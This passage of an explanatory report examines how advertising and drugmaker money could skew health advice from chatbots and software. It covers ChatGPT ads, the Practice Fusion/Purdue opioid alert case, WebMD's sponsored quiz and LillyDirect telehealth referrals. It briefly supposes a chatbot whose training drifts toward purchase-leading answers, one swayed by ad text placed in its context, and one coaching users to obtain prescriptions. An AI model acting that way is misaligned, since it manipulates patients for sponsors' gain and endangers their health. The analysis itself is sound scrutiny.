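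The best outside figures on how often health ads appear come from SE Ranking, a company that sells software for tracking ads. On July 23 it collected ChatGPT's answers to 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States. Ads appeared on 28.69% of those about healthcare, slightly more than the 25.94% overall. These figures do not show that OpenAI broke its own rules. Search Engine Journal notes that SE Ranking chose prompts with a commercial purpose and did not publish the list, so nobody can tell whether any resembled the exchange about the mother's headache. A proper check would involve sending ChatGPT hundreds of personal medical questions and counting the ads.

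SE Ranking also found that about one in seven ads, across all subjects, matched the prompt that produced it no better than a prompt picked at random. If the system often gets the subject of a conversation wrong when matching ads, it may also be wrong about whether the conversation is sensitive. But the two tasks use different checks, and OpenAI has good reason to be more careful about sensitivity.

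### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI mainly argues that advertising pays for access, because most users pay nothing and the free version is expensive to run. Users who object to ads can buy a more expensive plan or accept a lower limit on free messages. The company also says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

KFF found that many low-income users ask AI about health partly because of the cost of seeing a provider, so the argument that advertising widens access is strong in health. If advertising keeps a good chatbot free for these users, they may be better off even if some ads are unhelpful. But the people who see the ads are mostly those who have not paid to avoid them, and they may also be the least able to pay a doctor for a second opinion.

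To show that the arrangement works, OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. Neither result is good evidence of the quality of medical advice. Medical advice is a credence good, meaning that users often can't judge its quality even after following it, so their trust can stay high even when the advice gets worse. A user who never dismisses an ad may have ignored it.

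Critics doubt that OpenAI will keep to its principles under financial pressure. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) notes that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. OpenAI turned to ads after projecting a $14 billion loss for 2026 in internal documents. Adopting ads does not show that OpenAI will let them influence answers, which would be far more serious. But the company relaxed its original rule on health within two months, so users have reason to treat its current rules as provisional.

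### How an advertiser could still influence the advice

Users can add an ad to the model's context by choosing "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's menu, which lets them ask questions about it. OpenAI says that advertisers do not influence the replies. But advertisers write the ads, and in the Mount Sinai experiment, the text of an ad was enough to shift the choices of OpenAI's models.

A user might share an ad for a home cholesterol test and ask whether the test is accurate. The model may well answer critically, since the user has asked it to assess the product. The user then asks what to do about their cholesterol. OpenAI could not place an ad in a conversation about a sensitive condition, but the text of this ad is already in the conversation. If the user allows ChatGPT to refer to past chats, the text could also resurface in a later one. OpenAI documents these features, but whether they change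 medical advice is conjecture. The effect may be small, because few users are likely to share an ad and ChatGPT does not sell ads for the prescription drugs used in the experiment.

In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of a newer ad format called Sponsored Agents, which are chatbots that a business sponsors and that users can talk to after clicking an ad. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* describes one that answers questions, recommends products and collects potential customers' details. OpenAI's promise of independent answers applies to ChatGPT, but the agent serves its sponsor. If a clinic sponsored an agent and a user asked it whether a sore knee needed a scan, the user would be getting medical advice from a business that sells scans. This example is hypothetical, but hospitals and diagnostic companies are already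 eligible to buy ordinary ads.

Drugmakers may also be able to advertise in ChatGPT indirectly, through disease-awareness campaigns, which describe a condition and encourage people to see a doctor about it without naming a drug. Drugmakers often pay for such campaigns, and a company that already dominates the market for a condition can profit from them. Suppose a company sells 60% of the prescriptions for a disease and buys 1,000 clicks at $4 each. If 20 of those readers end up with a prescription, about 12 will take the company's drug, at an advertising cost of about $333 each, which could be cheap for a drug that patients take for years.

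Some of those 20 people will have had a real illness that nobody had noticed. Others may have symptoms so mild that treatment does them little good, and the sponsor earns the same from both. OpenAI's policy allows disease-awareness campaigns but leaves open whether a drugmaker can pay for one. Under the policy, companies whose main business is in a restricted category, such as healthcare, may be ineligible. Without evidence that a drugmaker has bought such a campaign in ChatGPT, this remains only a possibility.

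### Pressure on the product itself

The largest risk may come from decisions about how ChatGPT should work. In May, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that OpenAI aimed to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. It will almost certainly miss the first target. Even if the ad business had earned at an annual rate of $1 billion from January to August, $2 billion from September to November and $3 billion in December, it would have made only about $1.4 billion.

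The second target is much harder to reach. A rate of $3 billion a year is $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or less than one $4 click per user a year. To earn $100 billion a year from the same number of people, OpenAI would need $83 from each, or about 21 clicks. If the number of users doubled, it would still need about 10 clicks from each. OpenAI could charge more per click, but it would probably also have to show more ads, place them in more kinds of conversation, or make them more persuasive.

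OpenAI has already made changes in this direction. In February it said it would show the most relevant ad first, but by October its help page also listed advertisers' bids as a ranking factor. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or aim for a result such as a purchase. In August, OpenAI said it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. It has also been quick to open restricted categories. Its August 10 policy prohibited ads for legal services, but a revision later that month allowed them in the United States. OpenAI could allow ads for prescription drugs in the same way.

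All of these changes affect the ads, not the answers. A more speculative worry is that the answers will change too. The ad system matches products to the conversation, so an answer that recommends a blood-pressure monitor creates an opportunity to sell one, while an answer that recommends waiting a week does not. If OpenAI judged new versions of ChatGPT partly by their advertising revenue, training could gradually favour answers that lead to purchases, even if the model had no access to the ads. Comparing answers with ads on and off would not reveal the change, because the same model would produce both. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, and the company says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user.

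### What other companies do

Unlike OpenAI, Google allows ads for certain pharmaceutical products in its AI search features. Those features may still show fewer health ads than ChatGPT. SE Ranking found ads on 2.64% of the healthcare searches it ran in Google's AI Mode on June 30, about a tenth of the rate it later found in ChatGPT. However, it used a different list of searches for Google, and the Google result came from just 91 ads.

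Microsoft places ads below Copilot's replies, much as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude, so it has no health advertisers to satisfy, though it still has an interest in keeping its subscribers.

Meta uses conversations with its AI to choose ads on its social networks, except in the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea. A user might see a related ad days later in a different app and never connect it with the conversation. Meta says that it does not use conversations about health to choose ads. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who ask chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, points out that it is unclear how the company will enforce this. Meta's software has to identify which conversations are about health, but a new parent who complains of never sleeping could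 be talking about health, childcare or a noisy flat.

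## Drug-company money in medical software: Practice Fusion

In 2016 a drugmaker paid Practice Fusion, a medical software company, to change what its software suggested to doctors. Practice Fusion admitted this in 2020, and prosecutors published enough of its internal email to trace the deal from the sales pitch to the prescriptions. Unlike a consumer chatbot, the software followed fixed rules and was used by doctors. Nobody has documented a drugmaker paying to change a consumer chatbot's advice, and OpenAI does not allow ads for prescription drugs in ChatGPT.

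Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free electronic health records software, which they used to keep notes on patients and write prescriptions. It earned money partly from drugmakers, which paid it to create alerts. These messages appeared while a doctor was seeing a patient and suggested a question, a test or a treatment.

### Selling the alert

Practice Fusion accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) as true. The drugmaker it calls "Pharma Co. X" was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue sold extended-release opioids, which act over many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose and death than immediate-release ones.

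Practice Fusion asked Purdue for the money. Their first talks, in fall 2013, included a tool to check patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment, but the companies never built it. By March 2015, doctors had become more cautious and the average dose of Purdue's leading opioid was falling. Practice Fusion offered its software as a way to counteract this. It based its pitch on the "brand objectives" of three Purdue products. One objective was to reach patients who had never been prescribed an opioid.

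A Practice Fusion sales director calculated that the alert would earn Purdue 5.8 to 7.8 times its cost. A revised calculation predicted 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. The director told colleagues to leave the figures out of the written proposal and go through them with Purdue in person. Practice Fusion understood that it was illegal to sell an alert based on the sponsor's expected return.

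The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), which set out the charges, alleges that Purdue expected a smaller return, estimating first $2 for every dollar and later $1.31.

Even the sales director's forecast of 2,777 patients required very little change in any one doctor's behaviour. The alert reached 97,000 healthcare providers in its first five months, so that would be about one patient for every 35 providers. A skew that small could be worth millions of dollars to the sponsor, and no single doctor would notice it.

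As early as April 2014, one employee warned a sales representative that a banner could influence prescribing as ordinary marketing, but that indicating a sponsor's money had influenced clinical decisions had "legal implications". Chatbot companies rely on much the same distinction when they promise to show ads beside answers, not in them.

### How Purdue's marketing staff shaped it

Practice Fusion's clinical staff drafted the alert, and then its sales director and Purdue's director of electronic marketing proposed edits meant to increase prescriptions. Neither was a doctor. In January 2016 the marketing director asked for a box that doctors could tick after starting a patient on an extended-release opioid, hoping it would prompt them to reconsider the treatment. The sales director sent back a draft that listed these opioids as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer,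 who had no experience treating pain, approved the change.

In a contract that took effect in March, Purdue agreed to pay $959,700 from its marketing budget. Under its terms, the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of any specific Purdue product. Yet notes from the first design call defined success as more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs, with the word "APPROPRIATELY" in capitals.

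The finished alert went live on July 6, 2016, and had three steps. The first message prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, a second message suggested a longer pain questionnaire. A third called for a treatment plan and provided an alphabetical menu of options such as physical therapy, ordinary painkillers, surgery and opioids, including extended-release ones.

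While the companies were designing the alert, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. Staff at both companies read it but did not include its recommendations in the alert.

| | CDC guideline, March 2016 | Practice Fusion's alert, July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice for chronic pain | Treatment without drugs, or drugs other than opioids | No first choice; all options on an equal footing |
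| First opioid for a new patient | Immediate-release, at the lowest effective dose | Either kind, even for patients who had never taken opioids |
| Who may get an extended-release opioid | Patients with severe, continuous pain who have taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week | Also patients with milder pain, or with separate bouts of acute pain |

Every item on the menu was a real option for someone in pain, and doctors could ignore the menu. The skew came from the software's questions and from its listing of a dangerous treatment beside safer ones without a warning. A chatbot could do the same by repeatedly asking about one symptom, or by presenting a sponsor's drug and an exercise programme as equally suitable. But unlike the shifts in the Mount Sinai experiment, this problem would have been visible to a reviewer who compared the menu with the CDC guideline.

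### The effect on prescriptions

The alert appeared about 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed it in spring 2019. The company admitted that providers who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Prosecutors alleged that the alert caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), Practice Fusion would have to admit that claim only if it broke the agreement's terms.

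The higher rate alone is weak evidence, because doctors who treat more patients in pain would see more alerts and also prescribe more opioids. In *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, Li and Zhou (2025) made a better comparison by following 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the alert existed and about 52,000 doctors with similar specialties in the same areas who used other software. The table shows how many long-acting opioid prescriptions each doctor's Medicare patients filled in an average year. Long-acting opioids include Purdue's extended-release products.

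| | 2013–2015, before the alert | 2016–2018, alert active | 2019–2021, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Other doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Prescribing fell in both groups, but more slowly among Practice Fusion's users. After adjusting for differences between doctors, patients and areas, Li and Zhou estimate that the alert increased these prescriptions by 5.9% while it was active, or about 0.8 per doctor per year. They found no clear change in prescriptions for short-acting opioids, which suggests that the alert, rather than some general difference between the groups, caused the increase.

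At 0.8 extra prescriptions per doctor per year, these 5,401 doctors would have written about 13,000 in three years for Medicare patients alone. The prosecutors' figure for all of Practice Fusion's users is therefore plausible. If all users together wrote 50,000 extra prescriptions, the alert produced one for every 4,600 times it appeared.

Opioid prescribing fell among Practice Fusion's doctors, and anyone who looked only at them might have credited the alert. According to prosecutors, the companies encouraged that impression. At a public symposium, they reported that the share of treatment plans that included opioids had dropped from 33.1% to 20.2%, and concluded that such alerts can help doctors follow guidelines. They did not report prescriptions of extended-release opioids.

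The effect outlasted the alert. From 2019 to 2021, Practice Fusion's users still prescribed 11.6% more long-acting opioids than Li and Zhou would have expected without the alert. Doctors who had moved or changed employers also prescribed more, so returning patients cannot fully explain the difference. Li and Zhou think the alert had changed doctors' habits. State limits on opioid prescribing did not noticeably reduce this lasting effect, but it was smaller in states where the 2020 settlement attracted more attention. If chatbot users form habits in the same way, a company that discovers that its chatbot's advice was skewed should correct the software and tell the people who received the advice.

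### The penalties and the Anti-Kickback Statute

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, made up of a $25.4 million criminal fine, the $959,700 it had received from Purdue, and a $118.6 million civil settlement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the civil settlement also covered thirteen other alerts that drugmakers had sponsored, and claims that the company had obtained government certification for its software by deception. Practice Fusion admitted only the opioid scheme, and the other claims remain allegations. The company had earlier told investigators several times that it had found nothing troubling.

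Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to conspiring with Practice Fusion, among other crimes. In April 2026 a federal court ordered it to pay more than $5 billion in criminal penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*.

Practice Fusion's criminal penalty was about 27 times what Purdue had paid it. A company that cared only about money would expect to profit from such a deal if it thought the chance of getting caught was below about one in 27. Prictor (2022) writes in *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* that it is unclear how the scheme came to light. Whistle-blowers, who can receive up to 30% of the money the government recovers, started at least two of four similar investigations of medical software companies. The evidence that Purdue had bought the alert was in emails and contracts, which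 no doctor using the software could see.

Both companies broke the Anti-Kickback Statute, a US law from 1972. The law makes it a crime to knowingly ask for, accept, offer or pay anything of value in return for recommending or arranging the purchase of a medical product or service that a federal health programme may pay for. Each offence carries a fine of up to $100,000, up to ten years in prison, or both.

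The Practice Fusion case met each part of that definition. Purdue paid nearly $1 million, the alert suggested opioids, and both companies intended it to increase sales. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, paid for some of the prescriptions. Prosecutors did not have to prove that any patient received the wrong drug. The law could therefore apply even when a payment only shifts advice between two equally good treatments.

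But the law applies only when a federal programme may pay for the recommended treatment, regardless of who pays for the chatbot. If a chatbot takes a fee for recommending a brand of heart drug that Medicare covers, the fee could be an illegal kickback even if every user pays $20 a month for the chatbot. If the fee is for recommending a supplement or a cosmetic treatment that no federal programme covers, the statute probably does not apply. It may also not apply to a fee for recommending a clinic that accepts only private payment, although the words "may be made" leave room for argument when the clinic prescribes a drug that Medicare would cover for someone else. Other laws, such as those against deceptive advertising, could still apply, but prosecutors would not have the statute that was central to the Practice Fusion case.

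This gap matters because some chatbot users have no insurance, so no federal programme has a reason to examine what they buy.

### WebMD's depression test

An earlier dispute involved software for the public. In 2010 the health website WebMD offered a ten-question depression test funded by Eli Lilly, maker of the antidepressant Cymbalta. CBS News' *WebMD's Depression Test Has Only One (Sponsored) Answer* reported that every combination of answers, even one reporting no symptoms, produced the same result: "You may be at risk for major depression."

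A test that gives everyone the same result reveals nothing about the person taking it. If 8 in 100 visitors have depression and every visitor is told that they may be at risk, then 8 in 100 of the people who get that result have depression. The result is still hard to call false, because anyone may be at risk, and it sounds cautious. A chatbot that ended every conversation about low mood by suggesting a talk with a doctor about treatment would also sound cautious, and a sponsor that sells antidepressants would benefit.

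Unlike Practice Fusion, WebMD disclosed in a note that Lilly had funded the test, and an ad for Cymbalta appeared beside it. But the note did not tell users how much influence Lilly had over the questions. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *WebMD, Eli Lilly and a quiz about depression*, the psychiatrist Daniel Carlat pointed out that nine of the ten symptoms came from standard diagnostic criteria. The tenth was physical pain, and Lilly was marketing Cymbalta for patients with both depression and pain. Carlat claimed that Lilly's marketing team had chosen that question. WebMD stated publicly that its own editorial staff selected and controlled the content.

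Policy & Medicine's *Letters from Grassley* (2010) reports that Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked WebMD to provide by March 4 its contracts and communications about creating the test, including any with Lilly or other drugmakers. He also requested two years of figures on WebMD's funding from drug, device and insurance companies, according to MM+M's *Senator probes WebMD on depression test* (2010). Similar documents later settled the matter at Practice Fusion, but Carlat's claim about the pain question in WebMD's test remains an accusation.

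### OpenEvidence, a free AI tool for doctors

OpenEvidence has a business model close to Practice Fusion's, though nobody has shown that it does anything similar with sponsors' money. Its AI answers doctors' questions using medical journals. The service is free for doctors and earns most of its revenue from advertising. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that two-thirds of US doctors use it and that investors value the company at $15 billion, while doubts are growing about its reliability in treatment decisions. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, December 4, 2026) reported that the company would connect its service to hospitals' electronic health records for free. Doctors will then be able to consult it in the software where they look up patient records, which is also the kind of software where Practice Fusion's alerts appeared.

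An ad beside an answer is still very different from an alert that a drugmaker helped to write. It is like the banner that Practice Fusion's employee thought permissible in 2014. As with ChatGPT, the important question is whether the model's input includes the ads or any other material from sponsors.

Doctors' approval cannot settle that question. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that, in an independent study by Stanford and Harvard researchers, doctors chose its tool more often than all other AI chatbots combined. This is good evidence that doctors find the tool useful, but Practice Fusion's product also once ranked first for satisfaction among primary care providers, as Li and Zhou note. A paired test would be more informative, and hospitals could require one before connecting OpenEvidence to their records.

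### When the reader is a patient

Doctors have training, a legal duty to their patients and other sources to check, but these did not fully protect the doctors who used Practice Fusion's software from its biased suggestions. Li and Zhou found that doctors with more experience of long-acting opioids were less influenced by the alert. Most patients have no experience of choosing between drugs, so they may be easier to influence than even the least experienced doctor.

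Patients still need a doctor's agreement to get a prescription drug. This protection is weaker when the next step is a short online visit with a telehealth company that has links to a drugmaker. It is absent for supplements, home tests and the decision not to seek care.

Harm from a chatbot would also spread differently. A doctor who picks up a bad habit from software can affect the care of hundreds of patients, including some who visit years after the software has changed. A patient may ask a chatbot about a condition only once, but a popular chatbot can give the same skewed answer to millions of people, and no doctor or pharmacist sees those conversations.

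To act as a check, the doctor also needs an independent source of information. A drugmaker could reach the patient with a sponsored disease-awareness campaign in one AI system and advertise its drug to the doctor in another. The patient would arrive asking about the condition, and the doctor would look up the treatment on a page carrying the same company's ad.

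## Drugmakers' links to telehealth: LillyDirect and PfizerForAll

LillyDirect and PfizerForAll are websites where the drugmakers Eli Lilly and Pfizer describe illnesses and treatments. The sites connect visitors with telehealth companies, whose clinicians see patients online and can prescribe the drugmakers' products. Lilly launched its site in January 2024, and Pfizer followed that August. Neither site is a chatbot, but a chatbot that sent users to an online clinic would serve much the same purpose. Four US senators have published some of what the drugmakers pay and how often referred patients get a prescription.

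### From the website to the pharmacy

In May 2026, Eli Lilly's web page *Independent telehealth for obesity* listed three telehealth companies: Sesame for $59 a month with an annual subscription, WeightWatchers for $74 a month, and Form Health for $299 a month or an insurance copayment of $10 to $100. Lilly says it selected them carefully, and adds at the bottom of the page that they are only a few of the services available. The link to each company includes a tag that identifies the visitor as a referral from Lilly.

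The visitor registers with one of these companies, pays, and consults a clinician. If the clinician prescribes Zepbound, Lilly's weight-loss injection, the prescription can go to Lilly's own LillyDirect Pharmacy. Lilly sets the price there for patients who do not use insurance, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions for Healthcare Providers*. The health data company IQVIA (2026) reports that Zepbound and its rival Wegovy cost as little as $299 to $499 a month on the drugmakers' platforms, down from over $1,000.

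Pfizer's *See a doctor right away with telehealth* describes a similar path through a company called UpScript. The patient creates an account, answers a five-minute questionnaire, enters payment details for a $35 visit and talks to a doctor. The page also offers savings on Pfizer's drugs.

The table shows where payments occur. The contract sum comes from the senators' report, *Big Pharma's New Sales Scheme* (Durbin, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

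| Step | Who pays whom | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The drugmaker features a telehealth company | The drugmaker pays the telehealth company | $942,500 in total for Lilly's three contracts |
| The patient clicks through | No documented payment | None |
| The patient consults a clinician | The patient or an insurer pays the telehealth company | $35 a visit at UpScript; $59 to $299 a month without insurance at Lilly's obesity partners |
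| The clinician writes a prescription | Nobody, according to the companies | None |
| The pharmacy supplies the drug | The patient or an insurer pays for the drug | From $299 to $499 a month for Zepbound or Wegovy without insurance |

A patient who used Sesame and took Zepbound for a year would pay $708 for the clinic and roughly $3,600 to $6,000 for the drug. Most of the money is therefore spent on the drug, and that sale benefits Lilly, the company behind the website where the patient started.

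### What the senators found

Senators Dick Durbin, Elizabeth Warren and Peter Welch, all Democrats, and Bernie Sanders, an independent, released their report in July 2025. Durbin led a letter to the two drugmakers in October 2024 and wrote to five telehealth companies in March 2025, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin (2026).

The contracts generally run for three years. One of Pfizer's partners charges its clients between $510,000 and $2.45 million over the life of a contract, and another said it could not disclose its price for confidentiality reasons. All the companies told the senators that the drugmakers do not pay a bonus per prescription or contract for a set number of them.

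The next table covers patients Lilly referred between July and December 2024 and patients Pfizer referred between late August 2024 and January 10, 2025.

| Telehealth company | Referred by | Patients with a visit | Patients with a prescription | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form Health (obesity) | Lilly | 3,759 | 2,724 | 72% |
| 9amHealth (obesity and diabetes) | Lilly | 620 | 512 | 83% |
| Cove (migraine) | Lilly | 15 | 15 | 100% |
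| All three Lilly partners | Lilly | 4,394 | 3,251 | 74% |
| UpScriptHealth | Pfizer | 325 | 277 | 85% |

The 100% prescribing rate that the senators highlighted for Cove is based on 15 people. If Cove's clinicians normally prescribed to 90% of patients, they would still prescribe to 15 in a row about one time in five.

These figures count prescriptions for any medicine, so the share of referred patients who got a Lilly drug is unknown. The senators' figures on brands cover all of each telehealth company's patients, not just those who were referred. Lilly's products made up 66% of Form Health's prescriptions. At 9amHealth, 18% of patients received a Lilly drug and 3% received another drugmaker's brand-name drug.

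Some of the clinics made it easy to get a particular drug. Cove let patients choose one before the consultation and did not offer live video appointments. UpScriptHealth told clinicians in recruitment ads that they could complete 6 to 10 visits an hour, and counted a visit as complete when the clinician approved or denied a prescription request. Populus, a former Pfizer partner, told clinicians when a patient had come from the website for Nurtec, Pfizer's migraine drug. Other companies were more careful and required records from the patient's regular doctor or arranged laboratory tests.

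The strongest claim that referrals favour a brand came from Populus, a company that sold the service. In their 2024 letter to Pfizer, published by the Office of Senator Dick Durbin, the senators cite its co-founder's statement that more than 90% of eligible patients received the brand whose marketing they had clicked on. The co-founder had reason to make the service sound effective to drugmakers, and the figure depends on who counted as eligible.

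### The missing comparison

A prescription rate of 74% does not show that the referral changed anyone's treatment. People who look up a weight-loss drug on its maker's website are more likely than most to want it and to qualify for it. Form Health also screens people before they see a clinician. According to Eli Lilly's *Frequently asked questions*, dated July 2026, Form Health's patients generally need a body mass index of at least 30, or 27 with a weight-related condition. The rate also excludes people who followed a link from Lilly's site but never had a visit, and they outnumber those who did.

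According to the report, 83% of the patients Lilly referred to 9amHealth received a prescription, compared with 39% of all 9amHealth patients. This gap does not show that a referral from Lilly made a prescription more likely, because the patients Lilly referred may have been more likely to come for a drug. For example, suppose 9amHealth's clinicians prescribe to 90% of patients who come for a drug and 20% of those who come for other help, no matter who referred them. If 90% of Lilly's referrals and 27% of all patients came for a drug, the prescription rates would be 83% and 39%, the same as those reported.

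There is weak evidence that online patients ask for advertised drugs more often. Willis, Tham and colleagues surveyed 98 people, 85 of them medical students, for *Medical Students and Clinicians' Perceptions of Social Media Direct-to-Consumer Advertising*. Respondents who worked both online and in person reported more requests for drugs seen on social media than those who worked only in person.

Chad Ellimoottil, a telehealth researcher at the University of Michigan, made a similar point in *Drugmaker telehealth deals risk unnecessary prescribing, Senate probe finds*. He told Ovalle that without the data behind the senators' figures, it is hard to distinguish inappropriate prescribing from better access for people who need the drugs.

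A fair comparison would match patients referred by Lilly with patients who had the same weight, illnesses and wishes but reached the same clinic by another route. It would also check whether each prescription followed medical guidelines. A clinic could run an experiment by hiding the referral tag from a random half of its clinicians. If those who could see the tag prescribed Lilly's products more often, the tag would be the likely cause. The experiment would miss any pressure that affected all the clinicians equally.

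### Whether a flat fee removes the incentive

The drugmakers argue that clinicians decide independently. Lilly says clinicians may prescribe another company's medicine or a different kind of treatment, and both drugmakers told Ovalle that they do not reward them for prescribing their products. 9amHealth said that the senators had misrepresented how it works and that 61% of its patients receive no prescription.

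The companies also say that their sites improve access to care, and for some illnesses this is a strong argument. Treatments for flu and COVID-19 work only if patients start them within the first few days. Pfizer says UpScript can usually arrange a visit within 30 minutes between 6 a.m. and midnight. For patients with these illnesses, a high prescription rate could be a sign of good care.

*Ethical issues in direct-to-consumer healthcare* (Nagappan, Kalokairinou and Wexler, 2024) reviewed 86 publications and found that improved access was also the most common argument for selling healthcare directly to consumers. It appeared in 31% of them, while 70% raised concerns about efficacy or quality. The American College of Physicians objected to LillyDirect the day after its launch, calling the approach "primarily oriented around the use of telehealth services to prescribe a drugmaker's products"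 (Indianapolis Business Journal, *Zepbound raises profile of Lilly's direct-to-consumer sales initiative*).

A flat fee removes one incentive, because the drugmaker pays nothing extra for additional prescriptions while the contract lasts. But the drugmaker can choose not to renew. Lilly's three contracts averaged about $314,000. Suppose a clinic writes 3,000 prescriptions over three years and believes that writing 10% more would raise its chance of renewal by 10 percentage points. The higher chance of renewal would be worth about $31,400, or about $105 for each of the 300 additional prescriptions. If the clinic believes that Lilly ignores prescriptions when it renews contracts, the additional prescriptions would have no value to it in winning renewal.

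Lilly says it selects partners on quality of care, services offered, geographical reach and user feedback. It also has data that would let it consider prescriptions when choosing partners. The telehealth companies told the senators that Lilly learns how many of the patients it refers receive a prescription, and that Form Health reports the date of each patient's first Zepbound prescription. UpScriptHealth gives Pfizer the names of the clinicians.

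Drugmakers' telehealth partners change over time. Lilly's list of July 2026 names ten telehealth companies, including Form Health but not Cove or 9amHealth. Cove had prescribed to every patient Lilly sent, so its absence does not show that Lilly drops clinics that prescribe too little. A clearer example is Novo Nordisk, the maker of Wegovy, which formed a partnership with the telehealth company Hims & Hers in April 2025. Ovalle reports that the partnership collapsed two months later over concerns that Hims & Hers was selling an imitation of Wegovy. Eli Lilly's *Lilly and Hims & Hers expand access to FDA-approved Lilly medicines* (2026) later announced an agreement on November 6 that covers Zepbound.

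A clinic may earn more from the patients a drugmaker sends than from its contract with the drugmaker. Form Health saw 3,759 people from LillyDirect in six months. If half of them had paid for a single month at the 2026 price of $299, Form Health would have earned about $562,000, well above the average Lilly contract. So even when a drugmaker pays a flat fee, the clinic can earn more with each patient the drugmaker sends.

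Monthly fees would also encourage a clinic to prescribe something, because a patient who cannot get the drug they came for has little reason to keep paying. That would not necessarily be a Lilly product, but the clinic's wish to stay on Lilly's website would favour Lilly's brand.

### Four kinds of referral fee

A chatbot company could take a flat fee for featuring a clinic, as the telehealth companies do for working with the drugmakers. It could also charge a referral fee each time something happens:

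- a fee per click, when the user opens the clinic's page
- a fee per lead, when the user leaves contact details or starts to register
- a fee per completed visit, whatever the clinician decides
- a fee per prescription

Suppose an online clinic has $30,000 to spend on referrals from a chatbot. It expects 4,000 users to click, 1,000 of them to leave their details, 400 to complete a visit and 300 to get a prescription. That means 75% of visits lead to a prescription, which is close to LillyDirect's rate. The clinic could pay $7.50 per click, $30 per lead, $75 per visit or $100 per prescription. In each case the chatbot company earns an average of $7.50 per user who clicks.

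In a hypothetical doubtful case, a user has mild symptoms that probably need no treatment. After clicking, this user has a 20% chance of leaving their details and a 5% chance of completing a visit. A careful clinician would prescribe to one in five such patients, while a lenient clinician would prescribe to four in five.

| Paid event | Fee | Expected income from the doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
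| Click | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Lead | $30 | $6.00 |
| Completed visit | $75 | $3.75 |
| Prescription, lenient clinician | $100 | $4.00 |
| Prescription, careful clinician | $100 | $1.00 |

A fee per click pays the chatbot company as much for sending a doubtful case as for sending anyone else. In the simple model from the first section, a company that bears fifty cents for every dollar of harm would gain from sending this user if the harm was below $15. With a fee per prescription and a careful clinician, the limit would be $2. The clinician provides this protection, and most of it disappears if the clinician approves nearly every request.

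A fee per prescription also rewards the chatbot company for making a doubtful case look clear. Its chatbot could tell the user which symptoms to mention, or suggest asking for a drug by name. If this raised a careful clinician's chance of prescribing from one in five to four in five, the company's expected income would rise from $1 to $4. Under the other three fees, the company would earn nothing from such coaching once the patient has a visit. A fee per prescription is also the riskiest legally, since a payment for recommending a drug that Medicare may cover can violate the Anti-Kickback Statute.

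A company that owns both the chatbot and the clinic needs no referral fee, because it keeps whatever the patient pays.

### Chatbots that connect to these platforms

As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of a consumer health chatbot earning a fee for each lead, visit or prescription it sends to a clinic or drugmaker, or of a chatbot company being paid to send users to LillyDirect or PfizerForAll.

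Advertisers do pay fees per click. WeightWatchers buys ads in ChatGPT and is also one of the obesity services on Lilly's website. A ChatGPT user could click on a WeightWatchers ad, join the service and eventually get a prescription for Lilly's drug Zepbound. OpenAI would earn money from the ad and Lilly from the drug, without any agreement between them. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

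A chatbot may also send people to a drugmaker's site without being paid to. Lilly offers some of its self-pay prices only through LillyDirect, so a user who already has a prescription and asks for the cheapest way to buy Zepbound may need to go there. A more complete answer would also explain that the user can choose a different doctor or pharmacy.

The closest connection between a health chatbot and one of these platforms began in October 2026, when Counsel Health, a primary care company built around AI, launched a weight management programme that it offers directly and through LillyDirect (Gleeson, 2026, *Counsel Health launches AI-native weight management program, inks partnership with Lilly Direct*). Members can ask its AI questions for free or reach one of the company's doctors, usually within minutes (Pennic, 2026, *Counsel Health Launches AI-Native Weight Management Program*). The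 doctors can prescribe Zepbound and Foundayo, Lilly's weight-loss pill, but also Novo Nordisk's Wegovy. That choice is some protection against favouring Lilly, and there is no evidence that the partnership has changed the AI's advice.

Counsel's AI also follows up after the prescription, asking patients about their progress, monitoring how well they tolerate higher doses and flagging side effects. This could catch problems early and help people who would otherwise give up on a useful drug. But the AI's advice could also affect how long a patient keeps taking the drug, and each additional month of Zepbound can bring in $299 or more. A researcher could test for skew by describing the same nausea to the AI twice, once as a patient on Zepbound and once as a patient on Wegovy, and comparing how readily it suggests a lower dose, a different drug or stopping treatment.

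## Subscription telehealth: Cerebral and Done

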